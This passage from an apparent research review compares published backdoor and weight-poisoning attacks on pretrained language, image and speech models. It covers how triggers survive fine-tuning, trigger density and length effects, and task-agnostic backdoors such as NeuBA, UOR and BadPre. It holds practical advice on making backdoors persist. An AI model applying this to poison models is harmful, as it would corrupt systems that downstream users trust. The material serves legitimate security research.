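The first two columns are little help in judging proxies, because almost no backdoor survived even when the attacker used the victim's own data. Layerwise poisoning left enough of a backdoor to compare. If we subtract the unpoisoned model's mistakes, the IMDb proxy kept 88% of the effect that the victim's own data gave on SST-2, while the SST-2 proxy kept only 18% on IMDb. These shares are rough, because the poisoned models were two to five points less accurate on clean reviews than the unpoisoned ones.

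The two studies used different attacks and very different fine-tuning, but both found that a backdoor trained on long reviews works on short ones, while a backdoor trained on short texts loses most of its effect on long ones.

### Longer texts need more triggers

Li and colleagues suspected that text length was the cause, so they inserted more triggers into each IMDb review. They do not name the attacker's dataset for this test, but the one-trigger figures are identical to those for SST-2 → IMDb above.

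| Triggers per IMDb review | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 14.5 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 37.0 | 17.5 | 55.7 |

With ten triggers, layerwise poisoning did almost as well on IMDb as it had on SST-2 with the victim's own data. The trigger density was also similar, at one every 23 words on IMDb (ten in 230 words) and one every 20 words in an SST-2 test sentence. The match may be a coincidence, though, because plain data poisoning flipped 37.0% on IMDb and 12.0% on SST-2 at those same densities. The extra triggers barely changed RIPPLe's results.

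Shen and colleagues counted the triggers needed to change the answers of models poisoned with SST-2 using RIPPLES. They argue that any fixed number of triggers gives a misleading success rate, since one trigger may never work in a long text and many may always work in a short one.

| Victim's data | Average length in words | Triggers needed | Triggers' share of the characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 23 | 1.00 | 2.6% |
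| Amazon (product reviews) | 99 | 2.35 | 1.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 167 | 3.27 | 1.6% |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 299 | 4.03 | 1.2% |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 38 | 1.95 | 5.9% |
| Twitter (abusive posts) | 37 | 6.27 | 17.1% |

Among the four sentiment datasets, longer reviews needed more triggers, and the subject of the reviews made no visible difference. IMDb and SST-2 both contain movie reviews, but IMDb needed more triggers than Amazon or Yelp. The number of triggers rose more slowly than text length. IMDb texts were 13 times as long as SST-2 texts and needed four times as many triggers, so an attacker would not have to keep trigger density constant.

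Text length explains much less when the task changes. Texts in the OffensEval and Twitter samples were almost equally long, but Twitter posts needed three times as many triggers. They also needed more triggers than IMDb reviews, which were eight times as long. Twitter posts are not generally resistant to triggers, since Shen and colleagues' own attack needed only 1.14 triggers for them.

### Why fine-tuning matters more for long texts

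Yang and colleagues found that a trigger planted using only short texts could still flip the classification of long ones. They took a finished IMDb classifier, poisoned it with SST-2 by plain data poisoning, and tested it without further fine-tuning. With triggers inserted at the same rate of one per 100 words, the attack success rate on IMDb was 98.6%, compared with 34.6% when the victim fine-tuned after the poisoning. The two models had different starting points, so this isn't an exact before-and-after comparison. But it rules out the simplest explanation for the lower rate, that a backdoor from SST-2 is too weak for long reviews.

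One way to reconcile these results is to treat the trigger as competing with the other evidence in the text. Suppose a short negative review contains 2 units of evidence for "negative", a long one contains 6, and a freshly planted trigger adds 8 units for "positive". The trigger then flips both reviews. If fine-tuning halves its effect to 4 units, it still flips the short review but not the long one. A second trigger would bring the total back to 8 and flip the long review again. Real networks do not combine evidence this simply, but the example shows how the same amount of forgetting can leave a backdoor working on SST-2's short reviews while disabling it on IMDb's longer ones.

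The example also suggests why the length of the attacker's own texts matters. If the attacker trains on short texts, the poisoning loss is already low once the trigger outweighs 2 units, so further training does little to strengthen the trigger. With long reviews, the loss stays high until the trigger outweighs 6 units.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a version of embedding poisoning that needs no reviews. They cut Wikipedia passages to a fixed length between 5 and 300 words, added the trigger, and trained the trigger's embedding on the resulting text. Five-word passages were enough to attack an SST-2 classifier. On IMDb and Amazon, passages under 50 words gave poor results, while passages over 200 words gave success rates above 90%. They did not fine-tune these models after the attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's texts should be at least as long as the victim's.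 This is a fair rule of thumb, though the five-word passages that worked were shorter than the SST-2 sentences used to test the attack.

This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of length, because it changed only the number of words in the passages and kept their subject, style and source the same.

The number of triggers in the victim's text also seems to matter, separately from the text's length. When Yang and colleagues used SST-2 to poison the embeddings of finished classifiers, the attack succeeded on 95.9% of IMDb reviews but only 73.1% of Amazon reviews, which are about a third as long. Their rule of one trigger per 100 words would have given the average IMDb review two triggers and the average Amazon review only one. The change from films to other products might also have contributed to the gap.

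Part of what these studies call domain shift is therefore a mismatch in how densely triggers appear in the text. The attacker can correct this without knowing the victim's subject, by poisoning with longer texts or by inserting more triggers once the system is in use. An attacker who knows only that the victim classifies long reviews may be better off poisoning with long reviews of kitchen equipment than with short reviews of films.

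We do not know how large a part it is, because Li and colleagues left out two comparisons. They did not try ten triggers on a model poisoned with IMDb. One trigger flipped 44.0% of reviews on that model and 15.0% on the model poisoned with SST-2, and it is unclear whether more triggers would close the gap. They also did not insert ten triggers into reviews for an unpoisoned model. Ten nonsense words could cause some mistakes on their own, which would make the recovery to 55.7% look better than it was.

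A cleaner test would join SST-2 sentences with the same label into 230-word texts, poison the model with those, and then fine-tune it on IMDb. If dose is the main problem, the attack should regain most of its lost success even though the attacker's sentences have not changed.

### Spam reverses the pattern

Li and colleagues also swapped the two email collections, with a victim's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one trigger per email. They tested both a single trigger word and a pair of rare words that should activate the backdoor only when both are present. The table gives label flip rates. For unpoisoned filters, the rates were 0.7% on Lingspam and 0.4% on Enron.

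| Attacker's data → victim's data | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise poisoning | Layerwise, two-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingspam → Lingspam | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Enron → Lingspam | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Enron → Enron | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
| Lingspam → Enron | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |

The asymmetry is even larger for email than for film reviews. With a single trigger word, layerwise poisoning lost 2 points when the attacker used Enron in place of Lingspam, but 46 points when the attacker used Lingspam in place of Enron. All the filters scored at least 98.2 on clean email, so these failures did not come from damaged models.

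The backdoor disappeared when the attacker used Lingspam and the model was then fine-tuned on Enron, which is the opposite of what text length would suggest. In Shen and colleagues' samples, Lingspam messages averaged 884 words and Enron emails 327, so the attacker trained on the longer texts and the backdoor should have survived easily.

Dataset size is a better explanation. Lingspam contains fewer than 2,900 messages, so the victim's three passes of fine-tuning in batches of 32 take at most about 270 steps. *SynGhost* (2024), a paper on backdoors that respond to a sentence's grammatical structure, lists about 26,000 training emails for Enron, which would mean about 2,400 steps. A victim who fine-tunes on Enron therefore has roughly nine times as many steps to overwrite the backdoor. The attacker's five passes take about 450 steps on Lingspam and about 4,000 on Enron. Going from Enron to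 Lingspam thus combines long poisoning with short fine-tuning, and going from Lingspam to Enron does the reverse.

The results with matched data fit this account. Backdoors survived much better when poisoning and fine-tuning both used Lingspam than when both used Enron. But Li and colleagues did not hold the number of steps constant, so other differences between the collections could also be responsible, such as how easily a filter can recognise legitimate mail from each company or mailing list.

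The number of steps cannot also explain the film-review results. By Yang and colleagues' counts, three passes over SST-2 take about 5,700 steps in batches of 32, and three passes over IMDb take about 2,200. The victim with SST-2 trained for longer, yet its backdoor survived better. Text length seems to have mattered more than training length in this case.

The results for the two-word trigger are harder to interpret. It raised the Lingspam-to-Enron flip rate from 2.4% to 32.2%, but for film reviews it did slightly worse than a single word in all four combinations. The spam result might be another effect of dose, since each insertion adds two rare words instead of one, but the extra word did not help with reviews. Li and colleagues suggest that learning the connection between the two words makes the backdoor harder to erase. They do not explain why this would help with spam and not with reviews.

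### Poisoning with no data for the task

An attacker can use Wikipedia passages instead of a proxy dataset. Yang and colleagues argue that if a trigger forces the target class in every possible sequence of words, it must also do so in the victim's dataset, since the victim's texts are among those sequences. Training on every sequence is impossible, so the researchers used 20,000 Wikipedia passages as a sample. The passages were 300 words long for attacks on sentiment classifiers and 100 for attacks on classifiers that compare two texts.

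They also used question-matching data (Quora Question Pairs, or QQP) to poison a finished classifier that judges whether a passage answers a question (Question Natural Language Inference, or QNLI), and used QNLI data to poison a finished QQP classifier.

None of the victims in these tests fine-tuned after the attack. The figures were measured on finished classifiers immediately after poisoning, so we cannot use them to judge whether a backdoor would survive further training. The table lists the attack success rate first, then clean accuracy.

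| Victim's classifier | Attacker's data | Plain data poisoning | Embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Wikipedia | 81.5 / 62.4 | 100 / 92.6 |
| IMDb | Wikipedia | 98.9 / 50.1 | 98.6 / 93.6 |
| Amazon | Wikipedia | 22.0 / 89.3 | 99.9 / 97.0 |
| QNLI | QQP | 100 / 48.2 | 100 / 91.6 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia | 100 / 52.7 | 100 / 91.6 |
| QQP | QNLI | 100 / 27.0 | 100 / 91.4 |
| QQP | Wikipedia | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 91.4 |

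Plain data poisoning changes every weight in the model, so training on unrelated text damages what the classifier had learned. Many of the method's high success rates may have little to do with the trigger. After training on Wikipedia, the IMDb classifier got only half of clean reviews right, so it may have put nearly everything in the target class.

The QNLI classifier shows the same problem more clearly. After poisoning with QQP, its F1 score was 0.3 out of 100, which means it found almost none of the examples in one of its two classes and must have given nearly the same answer every time.

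The 27.0% score on QQP needs a different explanation. Guessing between two classes would do much better, so the classifier must have been systematically wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that the two tasks test different relations, and say that the model lost what it had learned from the original dataset. Mismatched class numbers could also have contributed. If class 1 means "yes" in one dataset and "no" in the other, a model that learns the attacker's numbering will tend to give reversed answers on the victim's data. A victim who trained a new task head would correct the numbering automatically.

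Embedding poisoning avoids all this damage by changing only one word's embedding. A text without that word passes through exactly the same network as before, so clean accuracy stays stable however poor the attacker's data are. The high success rates are more informative, because they suggest that the attacker can find an embedding that pushes a finished classifier towards one class without having any examples of its task.

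Fine-tuning may undo some of the damage from plain data poisoning. The finished IMDb classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.7% after poisoning with SST-2, while the corresponding model that the victim fine-tuned on IMDb reached 93.8%. Yang and colleagues did not try fine-tuning the QNLI and QQP classifiers, where the damage was much worse.

### Three answers to the same question

Results differ even for the most common pair of datasets, IMDb for poisoning and SST-2 for fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues report that plain data poisoning flipped the classification of 14.5% of triggered reviews, while Yang and colleagues report 94.2% and Li and colleagues report 14.4%. All three studies used BERT and inserted one trigger word in a typical sentence.

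| | Kurita and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2, success | 14.5% | 94.2% | 14.4% |
| SST-2 → SST-2, success | 100% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Clean accuracy with the IMDb proxy | 83.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| Model before poisoning | BERT as released | BERT already trained on clean texts | BERT as released |
| Attacker's training | 1,250 steps listed | Three passes, best version kept | Five passes, last version kept |
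| Victim's learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ if the same as for clean SST-2 models | 10 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two low figures are similar only by coincidence. Li and colleagues' 14.4% is not evidence against IMDb as a proxy, because SST-2 itself gave 12.0% under the same settings. Their high learning rate had removed the backdoor with both datasets. When they used SST-2 for both poisoning and fine-tuning and varied the victim's learning rate, plain data poisoning worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁵ but fell below 50% by 7 × 10⁻⁵.

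Learning rate can't explain the 14.5%, because the same gentle fine-tuning left a backdoor from SST-2 intact. The model with the 14.5% result also had low clean accuracy, which suggests that the poisoning itself went wrong. Yang and colleagues' procedure would have guarded against this. They started from a model that could already do the task, rejected versions that lost more than a point of clean accuracy, and chose the version with the strongest backdoor from the rest. The victim's learning rate may also have been lower.

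Several of these settings changed at once, so we cannot say which one mattered most. The failure may also have been specific to BERT or to one run, since Kurita and colleagues got 94.9% from XLNet with the same pair of datasets.

A later study adds to the disagreement. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) poisoned three language models with either IMDb or SST-2, then fine-tuned all of their weights on SST-2. Their attacks were "clean-label", meaning the attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence ("I watched this 3D movie") and a particular grammatical structure. Each cell gives the attack success rate after poisoning with IMDb, then with SST-2.

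| Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 77.6 / 45.8 | 13.8 / 44.7 | 33.7 / 36.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 68.2 / 77.3 | 9.4 / 27.5 | 14.2 / 99.7 |
| Grammatical structure | 67.9 / 88.0 | 58.5 / 79.2 | 47.2 / 92.3 |

The victim's own data gave the stronger backdoor in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is the rare word in BERT, the combination closest to the earlier experiments, where the proxy did better by 32 points. If longer training texts explain this result, they should also have helped the rare word in RoBERTa, where it lost 31 points. The model and trigger affect the size of the gap and, in one case, its direction. Zhao and colleagues give no rates for unpoisoned models, so some of the low figures may reflect ordinary mistakes rather than the backdoor.

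The gap also depends on how much of the model the victim changes. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The rare-word trigger then succeeded at least 98% of the time in all three models, with either dataset. The mismatch still reduced the grammatical trigger's success rate, which was 71% to 79% from IMDb and about 98% from SST-2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this kind of grammatical structure, unlike a rare word, may also appear in the victim's clean training texts, which would let fine-tuning weaken the trigger directly.

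*SynGhost* reports new runs of the older attacks, again poisoning with IMDb and fine-tuning on SST-2, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Layerwise poisoning reached 100%, up from Li and colleagues' 51.0%, as expected with a learning rate five times lower. Embedding poisoning also reached 100%, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. But RIPPLES reached only 7.7%, whereas both earlier studies that tested it on this pair of datasets found at least 99.5%.

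The scores in *SynGhost* are not directly comparable with the others, because its unpoisoned model scores 42.2% on SST-2, compared with 4% to 9% in the 2020 and 2021 studies. A different measure could explain that high baseline, but not why RIPPLES scored so far below it. The RIPPLES model was also about six points less accurate on clean reviews than the unpoisoned one, so the poisoning itself may have gone wrong here too.

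## When the victim's classes are different or unknown

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker knew the victim's classes. An attacker who poisons a general-purpose model often doesn't know them, because the victim might use the model to detect spam, sort news by topic or predict a rating from one to five stars.

A change of classes threatens a backdoor more than a change of subject does, because of what happens to the task head.

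### What the victim throws away with the old head

A model such as BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation z. The task head then computes a score for each class c, and the class with the highest score becomes the model's answer:

score_c = W_c · z + b_c

W_c is a list of weights for class c, and b_c is a constant. A victim with new classes replaces the old weights with small random ones and trains them on clean data.

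A backdoor can survive even when the victim replaces the head. Suppose the first number in z rises with praise, the second rises with sales talk, and the attacker has trained the model so that "cf" adds 6 to the first number. Adding "cf" to a bad review at (−2, 0) then moves it to (4, 0). If the victim trains a new head on clean product reviews, the head relearns that a high first number means a positive review, so it will still classify the bad review with "cf" as positive.

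If the victim trains a spam filter, its classification head will learn to use the second number and mostly ignore the first. Adding the trigger "cf" to a spam email moves it from (0, 3) to (6, 3), which changes only the first number, so the filter still labels it spam. Star ratings are an intermediate case, since the head would probably turn a large first number into four or five stars, which is close to what the attacker wanted.

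The attacker could instead make the trigger change a number that stays at zero in ordinary text. In that case, the new head's response depends on chance. In standard classifier training, the gradient for the weight that connects the j-th number to class c is

∂L/∂W_cj = (p_c − y_c) z_j

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If z_j is zero for every clean text, the gradient is also zero, and the weight keeps roughly its random starting value. The trigger then favours whichever class started with the largest weight. Real representations are less tidy, but the example shows how a trigger can strongly affect a new head and still push towards a different class each time a victim trains one.

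In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well backdoors built for one task work when the victim fine-tunes the model for another. They poisoned BERT with SST-2 film reviews, added a new head and fine-tuned the model on other two-class tasks. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Victim's task | Plain data poisoning | RIPPLES | Embedding poisoning | Layerwise, two-word trigger |
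|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 27.2 | 40.1 | 62.2 | 98.3 |
| Enron spam | 32.9 | 27.7 | 1.5 | 98.3 |
| Lingspam spam | 41.2 | 42.3 | 19.6 | 100 |
| Twitter abuse | 14.0 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 95.2 |

Embedding poisoning fits the explanation best, because changing only a trigger's embedding can do little more than make it imitate a word the model has already learned. A trigger that imitates a word suggesting a bad film is useful against another sentiment classifier but has almost no effect on a spam filter.

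The pattern is less clear in the other columns. Plain data poisoning did no better on IMDb, which has the same classes as SST-2, than on the two spam tasks. Layerwise poisoning worked on every task, and its trigger consistently produced class 0, although that class means something different in each task. Du and colleagues attribute this to the method poisoning every layer, which could explain why the trigger stayed strong but not why a new head would keep assigning it to class 0.

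Plain data poisoning and RIPPLES both scored 100% on a hate-speech dataset, but those scores are hard to interpret because even an unpoisoned model misclassified 76% of the triggered posts.

### From American to Swedish traffic signs

In the earliest of these experiments, described in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector on three classes of American signs: stop, speed-limit and warning. They poisoned it so that a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a sign would make it assign the sign to a random wrong class. They then adapted the detector, as a victim would, to Swedish signs, which the dataset divides into information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other.

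The victim kept the attacker's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, unchanged. The victim expanded the output from three classes to five and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The attacker did not plan for the new classes and relied on the features carrying over.

| Detector | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
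| American, unpoisoned | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| American, poisoned | 86.4 | 1.3 |
| Swedish, from the unpoisoned model | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Swedish, from the poisoned model | 74.9 | 61.6 |

The yellow square reduced the poisoned American detector's accuracy by 85 points, but reduced the accuracy of the Swedish detector derived from it by only 13. About 2.5 of those 13 points probably aren't due to the backdoor, since the square also made the unpoisoned Swedish detector slightly worse. For warning signs, accuracy fell by 23 points in the poisoned detector and 17 in the unpoisoned one, so the backdoor added only 6 points.

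The model still detected the trigger. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the yellow square was present, and these neurons also responded to the square in the Swedish detector. The new layers were trained on images without the square, so they had not learned any particular response to those neurons.

When Gu and colleagues multiplied the signals into these neurons by 10 before releasing the model, accuracy with the square fell to 49.7% and clean accuracy to 71.3%. Multiplying by 100 lowered them to 30.8% and 59.4%. Stronger signals caused more errors on images with the square but also reduced clean accuracy, and a victim could notice a detector that scored 13 points below a normal one.

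The attack in this experiment succeeds if it lowers accuracy, and the attacker did not choose which wrong class a Swedish sign would receive. Gu and colleagues had also built American detectors that classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, but the Swedish dataset has no class with either name.

### Guessing one class in advance

An attacker can target a particular class before the model includes it. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) calls this a latent backdoor and illustrates it with face recognition. Suppose a public model recognises celebrities but not Elon Musk. The attacker collects photos of Musk and trains the model so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same internal features as a photo of him. The attacker then removes Musk from the list of classes and releases the model.

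If Tesla adapts the model to recognise its own staff, it will add Musk as a class and train the new head on real photos of him. The head learns to connect Musk's features with his name, and because triggered faces produce the same features, it labels those faces as Musk too. The victim's clean data complete the backdoor, much as clean product reviews did in the praise example.

The attacker needs no data from the victim but still has to make a fairly specific guess about the victim's task and classes. They need examples of the target class and, if the victim's task differs from the original one, other examples of the kind of data the victim's task uses. For instance, to attack an iris scanner through a face-recognition model, they need iris images of the target and of other people.

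If the victim never adds the guessed class, the backdoor stays dormant. The trigger may still change the features, and a system without a Musk class might misclassify a triggered face as an employee who resembles him. But the attacker would not have chosen that employee or designed the attack to produce this error.

The attacker must also guess correctly how the victim will train. Yao and colleagues put the trigger in layers they expected the victim to freeze (leave unchanged). This was a reasonable bet for image models in 2019, when Google's and Facebook's tutorials recommended retraining only the last layer, and an attacker could include similar advice with the poisoned model. But Jin and colleagues report that the success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes all layers. Even a correct guess about the class doesn't help once training has changed the features meant to represent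 it.

Shen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a language model usually changes all its weights, so this approach is poorly suited to text.

### Triggers that belong to no class

The attacker can also avoid naming a class at all. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, introduced an attack called NeuBA that gives each trigger t a fixed representation v_t. The poisoned model f should produce that representation whatever the rest of the input says:

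f(x with trigger t) = v_t, for every input x

The attacker uses general text or images to train the model to produce a fixed representation, v_t, for any input containing trigger t. The attacker also continues the model's ordinary pretraining so that clean inputs still produce useful representations. When a victim adds a new classification head, that head assigns every representation to a class, including v_t. If fine-tuning leaves v_t mostly intact, every input with that trigger goes to the same class.

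Nobody knows in advance which class that will be. Zhang and colleagues therefore planted six triggers with widely separated representations, hoping that at least one would make the model predict the class they wanted. They tested the attack on six two-class tasks. BERT and RoBERTa classified sentiment, toxicity and spam, while two image models distinguished organic from recyclable waste, cats from dogs, and one type of traffic sign from another.

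The success rates were between 91.9% and 100% for each class in the language models and 100% in the image models. Clean performance stayed within half a point of that of the unpoisoned models. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with five different random seeds, which change the new head's starting weights, and reported the best success rate for each class. The class that a trigger hit changed from seed to seed. A real victim will probably fine-tune only once, so the attacker can't choose the best of five results.

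Later tests found NeuBA much less effective. Shen and colleagues tested the poisoned model that Zhang and colleagues had released. Its best trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average over all six was 31.0%. Reporting the best trigger instead of the average could explain much of the difference from the earlier results. It cannot explain why Du and colleagues, who trained their own version with three triggers, found an average success rate of 11.9% on SST-2, against 9.6% for an unpoisoned model. Their training may have planted the triggers less firmly. In Jin and colleagues' recent image tests, where the victim fine-tuned the whole model, NeuBA caused almost no extra errors in a ResNet-50 network.

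Shen and colleagues use the same basic idea but choose the fixed representations more systematically. BERT summarises a text in 768 numbers, and they set each one to 1 or −1. One version uses nine triggers whose representations change step by step from all −1 to all 1. The other divides the 768 numbers into three blocks and gives every number in a block the same sign, which produces eight combinations, one for each trigger.

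For every representation v, the second version also includes −v. In a two-class task, the sign of the difference between the two scores determines the predicted class. This difference is w · v + b for v and −w · v + b for −v. When |w · v| > |b|, the two differences have opposite signs, so the two triggers hit different classes. An attacker can therefore make it likely that two triggers will cover both classes without knowing what the classes are.

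Fixing a representation in advance does not prevent forgetting. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one poisoned model on increasing numbers of Amazon reviews. Most triggers kept working until the victim used about 128,000 reviews, and the attack failed at 512,000.

An attacker who does not know the victim's task also has a harder time choosing trigger words, because they cannot tell which words fine-tuning will overwrite. After fine-tuning on 8,000 Amazon reviews, Shen and colleagues had to insert "great" 8.4 times on average to change the model's answer, and "bad" 14.8 times, but "can" only 2.1 times. Sentiment training seems to have overwritten the words that matter for sentiment and left the others alone. Even "the", which appeared 40,124 times in the training reviews, needed only 1.7 extra insertions, so a common word is not always a poor trigger.

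### How many classes the triggers reach

Suppose each of n triggers lands at random on one of the victim's K classes, independently of the others. Each trigger misses the class the attacker wants with probability 1 − 1/K, so the chance that at least one hits it is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

| Classes | Chance with six triggers | Chance if all six land together | Triggers needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
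| 2 | 98% | 50% | 4 |
| 5 | 74% | 20% | 11 |
| 45 | 13% | 2% | 103 |

The two-class tasks that Zhang and colleagues used are therefore the easiest case. The team expects each trigger to work equally well with more classes, since it still leads to only one of them, but acknowledges that NeuBA is hard to apply when there are more classes than triggers.

The formula also gives the share of all classes that the triggers should hit on average, which we can compare with measurements. Shen and colleagues poisoned and fine-tuned their models ten times and counted the classes that at least one trigger hit. Each cell in the next table shows the share expected by chance, then the measured share. The doubled sets contain 17 and 16 triggers.

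| Task | Classes | Nine step-by-step triggers | Eight triggers with opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 92% / 75% | 90% / 95% |
| Subjects | 4 | 92% / 78% | 90% / 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 65% / 46% | 61% / 68% |
| YouTube, triggers doubled | 9 | 86% / 58% | 85% / 82% |

The step-by-step triggers did clearly worse than chance. Neighbouring triggers in that set have similar representations, so a head is likely to put several of them in the same class. The triggers with opposites did about as well as independent random ones. Careful spacing seems to have kept the triggers from clustering but given the attacker little advantage over chance.

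Du and colleagues tried to improve the spacing by learning the representations during training. Their method, UOR, pulls together the representations of texts with the same trigger and pushes apart those of texts with different triggers, so that the groups spread out over the representation space. An extended version also searches for trigger words that make this easier.

The average success rate of the triggers can differ greatly from the share of classes reached. A trigger counts as successful whichever class it sends texts to, but a class counts as reached only if some trigger sends at least 90% of texts there. For BERT, the table shows the success rate first and the share of classes reached second.

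| Task | Classes | Triggers | Classes expected by chance | Shen and colleagues' triggers with opposites | UOR with word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 6 | 82% | 98.5% / 75% | 99.8% / 100% |
| SST-5 (film ratings) | 5 | 6 | 74% | 100% / 60% | 100% / 80% |
| Yelp (star ratings) | 5 | 6 | 74% | 97.2% / 20% | 92.3% / 80% |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 10 | 15 | 79% | 36.7% / 0% | 93.9% / 70% |
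| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 15 | 67% | 65.8% / 21% | 89.9% / 64% |

On Yelp, the six step-by-step triggers had an average success rate of 99.6%, but they all made the model predict the same one of the five star ratings. An attacker who wanted a particular rating, and had no reason to expect one over another, would have had about a 20% chance of getting it.

This can happen even with two classes. On Twitter posts, three of Shen and colleagues' triggers with opposites succeeded 100% of the time, but all three produced the same class. Du and colleagues' method without the word search had essentially the same result. Depending on which class that was, the backdoor would have been either perfect or useless for an attacker who wanted abusive posts to pass as harmless.

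Real heads differ from the random model because they do not divide the space of representations evenly. The class with the most training examples may take up a large part of the space. Star ratings may cause a different problem because they form a scale. A representation far from that of any ordinary review could easily fall beyond one end of the scale and be classified as one star or five, and rarely fall in the narrow region for three. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tested these explanations.

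UOR with word search reached more classes than chance would predict on the tasks with four or five classes, and slightly fewer on those with ten and fourteen. The comparison slightly disadvantages UOR, because the chance figures count a class whenever a trigger lands on it, while the measured figures require a 90% success rate. The method was also less reliable in other models, reaching only 14% of the DBpedia classes in XLNet.

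Even when a trigger produces the class the attacker wants, the attacker has to query the finished system to find out which trigger it is. Zhang and colleagues identified each trigger's class by giving the model the trigger alone. Du and colleagues found that the model sometimes classified the trigger alone differently from the same trigger inside a real text, so they inserted it into the victim's validation texts instead. An outside attacker would have to write suitable texts and would need enough access to test several triggers.

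### Causing an error without choosing it

An untargeted attack succeeds if the trigger causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it causes the wrong answer the attacker wanted. With two classes, these are the same for any single text, because the only wrong answer for a negative review is "positive". With ten classes, there are nine wrong answers, so a high error rate is only weak evidence that the attacker can get a particular one.

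BERT learns partly by predicting missing words. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) trained it to predict random words whenever a trigger was present. This makes the representation of triggered text unhelpful, whatever the victim later uses it for. Unlike NeuBA, BadPre does not aim for a fixed representation, and the attacker does not choose the model's answer.

They fine-tuned the poisoned model on ten tasks, including judging grammar, comparing sentences, answering questions and finding names. On SST-2 sentences containing the trigger, its accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 92.2% for an unpoisoned model. On MNLI, a task with three classes, accuracy with the trigger fell from 83.9% to 33.0%. Both results are close to random guessing if the classes are about equally common. Question answering dropped less, from 75.0 to 60.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

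An untargeted attack can still produce a consistent answer, as it did on a comparison task where the model had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. With the trigger, the model recognised no matching pairs, and its accuracy was 31.6%, the same as answering "different" every time. Chen and colleagues had not chosen that answer, and the backdoor would have been useless to an attacker who wanted different sentences to pass as equivalent.

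The trigger also has to change the model's representation enough to affect later tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to predict antonyms instead of random words, the backdoor had almost no effect. They suggest this is because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts. Training a model to predict "cold" where it should predict "hot" hardly changes its representation of the sentence.

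Shen and colleagues similarly could not choose which wrong label the model gave when they attacked named-entity recognition, in which a model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place, organisation and so on, or as none of these. Their trigger cut the accuracy on words that belonged to names from 98.5% to 0%, mostly because the model stopped treating them as names. An attacker could use this to hide names from the system, but not to make it mistake a company for a person.

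Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) tested the widest range of tasks in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*. They poisoned HuBERT, a model that turns recorded speech into representations for other systems to use. The trigger was a siren in the background, and they trained the model to give any recording with the siren a representation close to a list of ones. They then built systems for nine tasks on top of the poisoned model.

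| Task | Measure | Poisoned, no siren | Poisoned, siren | Unpoisoned, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing words | Error rate | 11.4 | 98.4 | 14.4 |
| Transcribing speech sounds | Error rate | 5.4 | 99.8 | 8.2 |
| Spotting keywords | Accuracy | 94.3 | 28.0 | 93.3 |
| Identifying the speaker | Accuracy | 76.9 | 0.7 | 79.1 |
| Checking whether two speakers match | Error rate | 5.5 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
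| Tracking who speaks when | Error rate | 6.6 | 25.3 | 6.8 |
| Recognising the speaker's intent | Accuracy | 98.2 | 6.6 | 95.5 |
| Translating English into German | BLEU score (higher is better) | 15.9 | 0.9 | 14.2 |
| Recognising emotion | Accuracy | 61.3 | 34.7 | 61.2 |

The siren made every system much worse, and the last column shows that the noise itself was not the main cause. As an untargeted attack, it clearly succeeded on nine tasks the attacker knew nothing about.

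But the attacker has almost no control over the errors. With the siren playing, the speaker-identification system almost never names the right person, and the attacker cannot choose whom it names instead. If the system controlled a lock, an attacker could use the siren to keep the owner out more easily than to be recognised as the owner. Yun and colleagues do not claim that the attacker can control the errors. They argue that no target label could make sense for every task, since one system might answer "sad" and another might answer with a German sentence.

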